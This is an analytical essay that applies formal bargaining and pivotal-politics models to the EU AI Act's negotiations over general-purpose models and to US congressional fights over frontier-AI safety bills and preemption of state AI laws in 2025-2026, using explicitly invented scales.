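Nobody has published a test of these models on the general-purpose rules. A rough comparison can reuse the invented scale, with the Parliament's June mandate at 80, the Spanish tiers at 60 and codes of conduct without sanctions at 30. The December deal falls near 60 because it kept binding duties in two tiers. The models' predictions depend heavily on whether the Council's actual position was the Spanish tiers or the codes of conduct.

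| Model | Prediction if the Council's ideal point is 30 | Prediction if it is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Council makes a final offer | 30 | 60 |
| Nash solution, losses equal to distance | 30 | 60 |
| Nash solution, losses equal to squared distance | 38 | 67 |
| Midpoint of the two ideal points | 55 | 70 |
| Parliament makes a final offer | 60 | 80 |

If the Council wanted only codes of conduct, the deal was a success for the Parliament, and the models that favour the Council failed badly. But if the Council was still content with the tiers it had pursued in October, the deal gave it what it wanted. In Napel and Widgrén's model, the Council takes the position of its pivotal government. France, Germany and Italy were one state short of a blocking minority, so the pivotal government was probably more moderate than they were. That makes the higher figure more plausible, although the presidency acted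 in late November as if it were bound by the three governments' objections.

Much of that behaviour fits Schelling's argument. The presidency presented codes of conduct as its limit, and the Parliament's side had already shown that it was prepared to walk out. Tudorache also called 6 December "the last date". The Council turned out to have more room to concede than the presidency had implied. Anyone could work out that the three governments needed a fourth to block a deal, so the Parliament had reason to doubt that binding rules were impossible.

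A one-dimensional comparison also leaves out the other issues under negotiation. Suppose the Parliament cares more about model rules and the Council cares more about police powers, and each gets two units of satisfaction from winning the issue it cares about more and one from winning the other. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each chamber 1.5 units. If each instead wins the issue it cares about more, both get 2. The December result resembles such an exchange, with binding model rules for the Parliament and wide police exceptions for the Council.

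But there is no public evidence of an explicit trade, and the Parliament also cared a great deal about policing. Its other co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, had said in November that it "can't concede too much on law enforcement". Fatigue and time pressure may explain the concession just as well. Negotiators had no time for another trilogue before the end of the year, and European elections were due in June.

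None of the two-chamber models gives the Commission a role at this stage, yet the deal came close to the Commission's compromise text. The 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models, so the Commission was not acting as a Proposer defending its original draft. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission’s success in legislative negotiations*, describes another source of influence. The Commission often mediates between the chambers, and a mediator can steer them towards a text it likes. He compared Commission proposals with the final laws word by word and found that trilogues had not weakened the Commission's ability to protect its drafts. König and colleagues also found that Commission support made the Council more likely to win in conciliation, even though the Commission has no vote there.

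### Did European AI companies decide the outcome?

A rival explanation puts less weight on procedure and more on lobbying. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the large American technology companies, captured the process and undermined the law. Wang gives the main role to the smaller European companies. Using drafts, company position papers and lobbying records from June 2022 to December 2023, he finds that EU lawmakers resisted the multinationals until mid-2023 but gave way after European start-ups became involved. In his account, the start-ups had better access to their own governments, made technical claims that seemed more credible, and could appeal to Europe's wish for technological independence.

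The timing supports Wang on one point. Neither the voting rules nor the Parliament's mandate changed between June and November, so a bargaining model cannot explain why France and Germany turned against binding duties, but lobbying can. In the models' terms, lobbying moved some governments' ideal points, and the bargaining then started from these new positions.

Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the final text. If the companies had decided the outcome, the law should have contained codes of conduct instead of binding duties, the three governments' central demand. Wang describes the result as limited duties for a few high-impact models and self-regulation for nearly all others. This understates the regulation of the lower tier, whose documentation, copyright and training-data duties are binding. The main exception is for open-source models, which are exempt from some documentation duties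 unless they pose systemic risk.

The companies may have had more success with the boundary between the tiers. When the negotiators chose 10²⁵ operations, the Commission thought the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the stricter duties would initially have fallen on the European start-ups' American competitors. That threshold suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but it also suited legislators who were mainly worried about the most powerful models, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the companies influenced it. Comparing the thresholds proposed in different drafts with the dates of company meetings with each government would provide better evidence.

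## Filibuster and veto thresholds for the frontier AI bills in Congress

Like an EU law, a bill in Congress needs majorities in two chambers, but it often also needs 60 Senate votes for cloture or two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) models lawmaking by identifying the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill clears those thresholds.

### The pivotal politics model

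Krehbiel places legislators, the president and existing law on one line and treats Congress as a single chamber. The median legislator proposes a new law. Opponents can filibuster it by prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and the president can veto it.

In this invented example, 100 senators have ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and higher numbers mean stricter AI rules. The president is at 10.

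1. The president will veto a stricter law, so its supporters need 67 votes. The 67 strictest senators are those from 34 to 100. The senator at 34 is therefore the veto pivot, and she rejects any tightening of a law that is already at 34 or above.
2. The president will sign a more lenient law, so its supporters need only the 60 votes for cloture. The 60 most lenient senators are those from 1 to 60. The senator at 60 is the filibuster pivot, and she rejects any loosening of a law at 60 or below.
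3. Nobody can change a law between 34 and 60. This range is the gridlock interval.

Outside the interval, the agenda-setter formula gives the result, with the median senator (at about 50) as the Proposer and the pivot as the approver.

| Existing law | Deciding senator | Texts she accepts | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 10 to 58 | 50 |
| 24 | 34 | 24 to 44 | 44 |
| 45 | 34 or 60 | None that the other side would also accept | 45 (no change) |
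| 66 | 60 | 54 to 66 | 54 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 to 80 | 50 |

If a president at 80 takes office, the veto protects strict laws instead of lenient ones, and the interval moves to 41–67. Congress can then tighten a law at 37, which it could not do under the old president, because the senator at 41 accepts anything up to 45. The model therefore implies that policy changes mainly after elections that move the pivots or replace the president.

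A pivot can also demand concessions. In December 2009, Democrats needed all 60 members of their Senate coalition to end debate on health care reform. Stevenson (2026) recounts in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that they had to make concessions across a group that ranged from liberals to senators from conservative states.

### Tests of the model and the role of parties

Krehbiel wanted to explain why gridlock is common but not constant, and why the bills that do pass usually have large majorities from both parties. He found that Congress passed fewer major laws when the gridlock interval widened. Once he accounted for the interval, it made little difference whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. He also found that legislators close to the relevant pivot were more likely to switch sides between repeated cloture votes, or between a bill's passage and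 the vote to override its veto.

Such tests are limited because researchers can rarely observe where existing law lies on the line. They usually count laws instead, and many things affect that count.

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins offer a rival model in which the majority party's leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of their own members would dislike the result. Let m be the median of the whole chamber and M the median of the majority party. If a bill reaches the floor, members amend it to m. The leaders therefore block any bill that would change an existing law between m and 2M − m, because the party's median member likes that law at least as much as m. With m = 50 and M = 30, the leaders protect laws from 10 to 50. If the other party wins control and its median is at 70, its leaders protect laws from 50 to 90.

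Cox and McCubbins showed that the House majority party very rarely opposes a bill that passes, while the minority often does. Krehbiel had argued that party members might vote together simply because they want the same things. Later tests suggest that parties have an independent effect. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg found in 2003 that gridlock intervals explained legislative output better when they accounted for party influence on members' votes. In 2011, Jesse Richman used candidate surveys to estimate where existing policies lay and found support for a model that combines pivots with party control of the agenda.

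The House in 2026 looks more like Cox and McCubbins's model than Krehbiel's, which has no Speaker who could hold a bill back. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, was saying that AI companies "can self-police". Still, the bills had left committee a few months earlier at most, and delays of that length are normal.

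### Vote counts for the Congress that starts in January 2027

Democrats came out of the November 2026 elections with 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with them. Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska settled the total. For the House, Stevenson cites an NBC News estimate of 259 Democrats and 176 Republicans, so the House numbers below could still change slightly. The table shows how many Republican votes a stricter AI law needs if every Democrat votes for it.

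| Step | Congress elected in 2024 | Congress elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloture in the Senate | 13 | 4 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 20 | 11 |
| Majority in the House | 3 | 0 |
| Veto override in the House | 75 | 31 |

For each Democrat who defects, a bill needs one more Republican vote. The exception is a simple majority in the new House, where Democrats could lose 41 votes before needing a Republican. Several of the new Democratic senators represent states that usually vote Republican.

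Cloture in the Senate takes 60 votes no matter how many senators vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. A veto override takes two thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number needed. If four Republicans stayed away, 64 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need eight other Republicans instead of 11.

Abolishing the filibuster would not help Democrats pass a law that the president opposes, because they would still need 67 Senate votes to override his veto. The political scientist Sarah Binder made this point to Stevenson, and she doubts that Democrats will try. Budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster, is open only to tax and spending measures, and the president can veto those too.

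Binder also observed that few senators stand near the ideological centre, so a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move far enough to attract a dozen or more. Twelve would bring the total to 68, one more than a veto override requires. In Krehbiel's terms, the Senate's filibuster pivot and veto pivot may be close together, which matters for the size of the gridlock interval. However, Binder was speaking about legislation in general, and an override would also need 31 Republicans in the House.

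### The Senate talks of September 2026

The most serious attempt at a bipartisan frontier AI bill in 2026 came before those elections. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback earlier but did not take part in the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

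The senators did not publish a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

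On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, she described renewed disputes about how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

One dispute was over testing. Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Republicans wanted industry to help set the standard. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, thought companies should first work out their own rules and Congress could then put some of them into law. Cantwell rejected a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

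Campaign groups took a similar line to Cantwell's. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no replacement of strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They called this the minimum they expected from a federal law, so a Democrat who accepted less would have faced public criticism from her allies.

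President Trump opposed the idea, calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, his committee could not take up a bill until the lame duck session between the election and January.

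The standstill fits Krehbiel's model, though it is not a demanding test. Even with the votes of all 47 Democratic senators, overriding the president's expected veto of an AI law required 20 Republicans. Agenda control by the majority party explains less here than in the House, because the majority leader helped write the bill. But neither account predicts that senators would spend weeks on a bill that could not pass. They may have thought that Trump would change his mind, or wanted voters to see them working on the problem.

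In October, Cantwell set out her own plan, based on six principles and covering catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). As the committee's senior Democrat, she would normally become its chair in January, which would make it harder to negotiate a bill without her.

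### The three proposals of December 2026

Members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals by early December. Representative Lori Trahan released a detailed summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service). An earlier version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden some state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service).

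*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
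| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |

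Schiff had already argued in September for monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that only legislation could make every company accept them.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In effect, the center could ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and describes the bill as a minimum standard that state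 laws could exceed.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. Even if the Act became law on the first day of the new Congress, most of its duties would not begin until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Maloy. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Maloy's support counts as one of the 31 House Republican votes needed to override a veto, but it does not establish how any Republican senator would vote.

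### What could pass with and without the president

Nobody has published estimates of where these bills or the pivots lie, so the numbers in this reconstruction are invented. The scale runs from 0 (no federal duties) to 100 (a ban on the most advanced AI), with the fallback at 10 to represent state laws and voluntary arrangements.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison supports the order of the three December bills, but not the distances between them. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is the strictest, and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A draft that the AI developer Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is at the lenient end. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

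A pivot who wants stricter rules than the fallback, at 10, accepts a bill at x if her ideal point is at least (x + 10)/2, the midpoint between the two. Suppose the fourth most favourable Republican senator is at 30. She accepts anything up to 50, so 50 is the strictest bill that can get past a filibuster. Suppose also that the 11th Republican senator is at 25 and the 31st House Republican is at 20. The House member accepts nothing above 30, so 30 is the strictest bill that can survive a veto.

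| Proposal | Invented position | Ideal point the pivot needs | Passes if the president signs? | Passes over a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | 20 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Original FRONTIER Act | 30 | 20 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| September Senate draft | 40 | 25 | Yes | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | 50 | 30 | Yes, barely | No |
| MONITOR Act | 60 | 35 | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | 70 | 40 | No | No |
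| Sanders's ban | 100 | 55 | No | No |

The column on signing assumes that the president would sign any bill that got past a filibuster. If he likes the fallback best, he will sign nothing stricter, and the limit is 30. If his ideal point is 25, he will sign laws up to 40. If it is 30 or higher, the fourth Republican senator becomes the constraint, and persuading the president further gains nothing.

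These results depend heavily on how far apart the Republicans are. If Binder's remark holds for AI and extends to the House, the 11th senator and the 31st House member might both be at 29. The limit for a law passed over a veto would then be 48, and the president's opposition would barely matter. But if the fourth Republican senator is at 12, even Anthropic's draft fails. The draft might also belong lower on the scale, because Hashim argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to block a dangerous model.

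State laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in 2027, also affect the calculation. If they raised the fallback to 20, the fourth Republican senator would accept a federal law only up to 40. The fallback would be closer to what she wants, so she would have less reason to accept a law that goes too far. This assumes she cares only about how strict the rules are, not whether they vary by state.

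The model also assumes that a legislator who votes for a bill will vote to override its veto, since the policy has not changed. But Krehbiel's data on vote switching show that presidents can win back some legislators near the pivot. A Republican who defies Trump might also face a primary challenger, so the real limit for a law passed over his veto is probably lower than policy preferences alone suggest.

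Trump's position is hard to place on a line that measures only strictness, because he may object less to strict rules than to Congress writing them. He opposes new legislation, yet Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what his administration already does.

### Does AI divide the parties?

Counting Democrats and adding the most favourable Republicans assumes that legislators line up on AI roughly as they do on other issues. Krehbiel's model requires only that they can be ordered along a single dimension, which does not have to be left to right. If their order on AI is different, the pivots may be different people, and party totals may be a poor guide to the votes.

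The most detailed evidence comes from the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how four AI regulations passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties at first. Neither party "owned" the issue, and legislators deferred to academics and other experts without a party label. Advocates could also choose whether to present AI as a matter of insurance, employment or policing, which let them avoid areas where the parties already disagreed.

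That opening narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which the parties had fixed positions, lobbying became better organised, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures disagreed over stronger ones. The last finding suggests that Republican support may drop faster than the table above implies as bills move from transparency to licensing and government standards.

The study provides limited evidence about Congress. Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, which makes bipartisan success look more common than it was. The study also predates the state laws on frontier models, as does Parinandi and colleagues' study of state votes, which found a party divide on consumer protection.

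Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly sponsored several AI safety bills. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control. A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns. The Democrat Adam Schiff worked with the Republican Jim Banks on a narrower bill to help companies share information about security threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). In mid-September, Representatives Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*,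 2026).

Members of Congress risk little by sponsoring a bill, however, and none of the bipartisan safety bills had enough support for a floor vote by September. Republicans were divided. Trump dismissed the danger, while Hawley wanted mandatory tests. Democrats disagreed about the original FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden state laws. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the nationalist right, appeared at the same event against uncontrolled AI. If senators follow that pattern, the four Republicans most willing to regulate AI could include populists such as Hawley as well as the moderates who usually decide close votes, and some business-minded Democrats might be missing from the 56.

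Whether to preempt state laws is a second question, and senators who agree on how strict a bill should be may disagree about preemption. Cruz and Thune's draft combined preemption with a power to block models, so a Republican who disliked the power might have accepted it in return for a single national rule. In the invented example, if preemption were worth ten points of strictness to the fourth Republican senator, her limit would rise from 50 to 60, and a bill as strict as the MONITOR Act could get past a filibuster. But preemption could also lose Democratic votes. If it won over three more Republicans and lost five Democrats, the bill would have two fewer votes.

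The December bills drop that bargain, perhaps because their backers concluded that preemption loses more votes than it wins. Not every Republican wants preemption. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican backer, praised the bill for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

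## Committee and floor control in the fight over state AI laws

In Congress, a committee chair or party leader can usually keep a bill from getting a vote, even if most members support it. Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws first tried to get around this in 2025 by attaching preemption to bills that Congress could hardly refuse to pass. In 2026 they offered new federal duties on developers in exchange for preemption. Neither approach had produced a law by early December 2026.

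### Committees as gatekeepers

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay worked out in 1983 when a committee should release a bill. Their committee can hold a bill back, but once it lets the bill go, the chamber can amend it freely and will move it to the median member's ideal point, m. A committee with its ideal point at c therefore releases a bill only if it likes m better than the fallback law q:

|m − c| < |q − c|.

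In this invented example, higher numbers again mean stricter AI rules. The committee's ideal is 20, the median member's is 50, and the fallback is 10. Releasing a bill would put the law 30 points from the committee's ideal, while the fallback is 10 points away, so the committee blocks the bill. The result changes if the committee has other powers.

| Committee's power | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hold the bill back, with free amendments if it is released | 10 (no change) |
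| Propose a text under a closed rule | 20 |
| Veto the final text after the chamber amends it | 30 |

With a veto at the end, the committee can safely release the bill, because the chamber knows the committee will reject anything above 30. The median member prefers this outcome to the other two, so a chamber may be better off with a committee that can veto the final text than with one that can only block bills at the start.

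*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) argues that committees get their power from a veto late in the legislative process. Their power to block bills early is fragile, since 218 House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition. But when the House and Senate pass different versions, committee members help write the final one and can stop changes they dislike. Other members who foresee this have less reason to defy the committee earlier. Shepsle and Weingast found that bills released by petition almost never became law. Exceptions include the 2025 law on releasing the government's Jeffrey Epstein files, which followed a successful petition.

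### Why chambers accept closed rules

In the example, the chamber gains by promising the committee a closed rule, because a law at 20 is closer to the median than one at 10. But the promise is hard to keep, because once a bill at 20 reaches the floor, the median member would rather open it to amendment and move it to 50.

Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, modelled a chamber that chooses the rule by majority vote only after seeing the committee's bill. He found that the chamber almost always chooses the closed rule when the bill covers more than one issue. The committee can almost always write such a bill so that some majority prefers it to the result of free amendment, which gives that majority a reason to vote to bar amendments.

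Banks also found that a closed rule can produce almost the same result as an open rule. A closed rule is therefore weak evidence that a committee got much of what it wanted.

A bill that combines preemption with safety duties has at least two dimensions. If members could amend it freely, one majority might remove the preemption and another might weaken the duties. Its sponsors therefore need a way to prevent separate votes on its parts.

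### Bills that divide the majority party

As Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012) summarise Cox and McCubbins's theory, members of the majority party act as a cartel by delegating control of the agenda to committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee. Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* describes lawmaking as a series of votes on different issues. A party that cannot move any single law away from the chamber's median can still change the overall result by keeping some issues from a vote.

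This can stop a bill that has a large majority. Suppose the House has 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, and all the Democrats and 90 Republicans favour an AI safety bill. It would pass 305 to 130, but most Republicans would be on the losing side in a chamber their party controls. Political scientists call this a "roll", and Republican leaders would avoid it by not scheduling the bill.

If controlling the agenda had no political downside, the majority party would never be rolled. In *The Costs of Agenda Control*, a chapter of the same book, Cox and McCubbins explain that leaders can face intense public pressure over a bill that a president from the other party supports. House Republicans did not face this pressure on AI in 2026, because the president was from their own party and opposed new rules.

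Parties also differ in how well they control the agenda. In a study of state legislatures, Shor and Kistner found that Republican majorities were rolled, meaning a bill passed despite opposition from most of their members, about four times as often as Democratic ones. If Congress is similar, the Democratic majority that takes over the House in January may let fewer such bills through.

The eleven AI bills that Saxena found still waiting for the House floor in mid-September 2026 are at least consistent with the cartel theory. One would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The same week, Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers disagreed about AI even within their own parties.

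Lack of floor time is another possible explanation, although the House found time in September for a bill on the energy costs of data centers. Senate Democrats then blocked that bill as too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). A better test would require counting the House Republicans who supported each of the eleven bills, and nobody has published such a count. Any of the eleven not enacted before this Congress ends will lapse.

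Senators can try to skip the committee and the floor schedule by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Republican John Kennedy tried this in mid-September with his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

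On 29 September the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Warner promised to keep pushing his AI bill, but the Senate had left until after the elections, and the bill has not become law. A senator can easily object, so we can't tell from these episodes how many votes either AI bill would have won.

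### What a must-pass bill changes

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill makes legislators choose between the whole package and losing the must-pass bill, instead of between the measure and existing law. Let b be a legislator's gain from the measure, which may be negative, and d her gain from the must-pass bill. She accepts the package if b + d is at least zero.

That assumes rejection kills the must-pass bill. If leaders would instead bring it back without the measure one round later, rejection is worth δd, and she accepts the package only if

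b + d ≥ δd, or b ≥ −(1 − δ)d.

In this invented example, five legislators each gain 4 from a defense bill but disagree about preemption.

| Legislator | Gain from preemption | Votes for it alone? | Votes for the package if the defense bill would die? | Votes for the package if a clean bill would follow (δ = 0.9)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | −1 | No | Yes | No |
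| 4 | −2 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | −6 | No | No | No |
| Result | | Fails 2–3 | Passes 4–1 | Fails 2–3 |

In the last column, rejecting the package is worth 3.6, more than legislators 3 and 4 would get by accepting it. If delay were more harmful, with δ at 0.5, rejection would be worth only 2 and both would accept. Attachment therefore works best shortly before a deadline that would be harmful to miss.

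The outcome also depends on the amendment rule. If the chamber could vote separately on removing preemption, legislators 3, 4 and 5 would vote to remove it, and the chamber would then pass the defense bill unanimously.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 under a closed rule. Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill. The vote was close to the ideal case for attachment, because members who cared about taxes could not vote on AI separately.

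Republicans were using budget reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they do not change spending or revenue, or do so only incidentally to their main purpose. Keeping such a provision against an objection takes 60 votes. A plain moratorium on state AI laws was vulnerable, so the Senate Commerce Committee under Cruz tied it to federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, allowed a version of this. The condition helped the moratorium survive the budget rules but weakened it, because a state could turn down the money and keep its laws.

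Reconciliation also exposed the moratorium to amendments from which it had been protected in the House. Before the final vote, senators can propose an almost unlimited number of amendments in a session called a "vote-a-rama". Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect laws such as her state's ban on unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions, but a day later she withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium altogether.

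On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis voted against. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since supporters gain nothing by sticking with a provision that is certain to lose. Republicans also had few votes to spare on the budget bill, which passed later that day only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Dropping the moratorium was therefore the safer choice for those who mainly wanted the tax cuts.

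### The 2025 defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill, with Trump's public support. The defense bill looked like a better vehicle because the Byrd rule does not apply to it and because, in recent years, committee leaders from both chambers have negotiated a final text that members then accept or reject as a whole. The simple model of attachment suggests that preemption should have passed.

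Democrats opposed the plan, as did Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on it in early December and said that leaders would look for another place for the measure. The Senate passed the defense bill without the measure by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). He had already issued an executive order against state AI laws.

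The clean-bill version of the model explains this better. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so opponents of preemption had little reason to fear that resisting it would leave the country without one. The leaders who wanted preemption also had to pass the defense bill, which needed Democratic votes for cloture in the Senate. A fight over preemption would have taken time and lost them votes.

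The negotiators who wrote the final text also had something like Shepsle and Weingast's late veto, because they could leave out a provision without a recorded vote on it. The same process can remove a measure with broad support. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to take the Gain AI Act, which would limit chip exports, out of the defense package.

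### From three years of preemption to none

After two failed attempts to attach preemption to other bills, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to make preemption itself more attractive. On 4 June 2026, they and four colleagues from both parties released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy the models.

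The distinction would still have affected important laws. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt part of California's watermarking law and the state's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois, but state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

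In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks. These would cover risks of a model killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, including risks from a model that evades oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The sponsors also included a renewal, through fiscal 2035, of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Other disputes had held up that renewal, so including it could have won support from members who cared little about AI.

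The bargain still had opponents among industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already bought advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. The letter that ARI and its allies sent to the Senate in September was signed by both Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative one. With opponents on both sides, a sponsor could not win enough votes just by moving the bill towards one party.

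Obernolte introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Franklin said the bill covered only companies with large investments in AI research and development. Trahan's November revision dropped the central concession to supporters of preemption.

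| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Revised FRONTIER Act, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead backers | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan | Trahan |
| State laws | Overrides rules on AI development for three years | Uniform national standards override some state rules | Stronger state laws remain |
| Main federal duties | Published safety frameworks, with daily fines | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Evaluations by independent organisations |
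| Government power to block dangerous models | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Yes |

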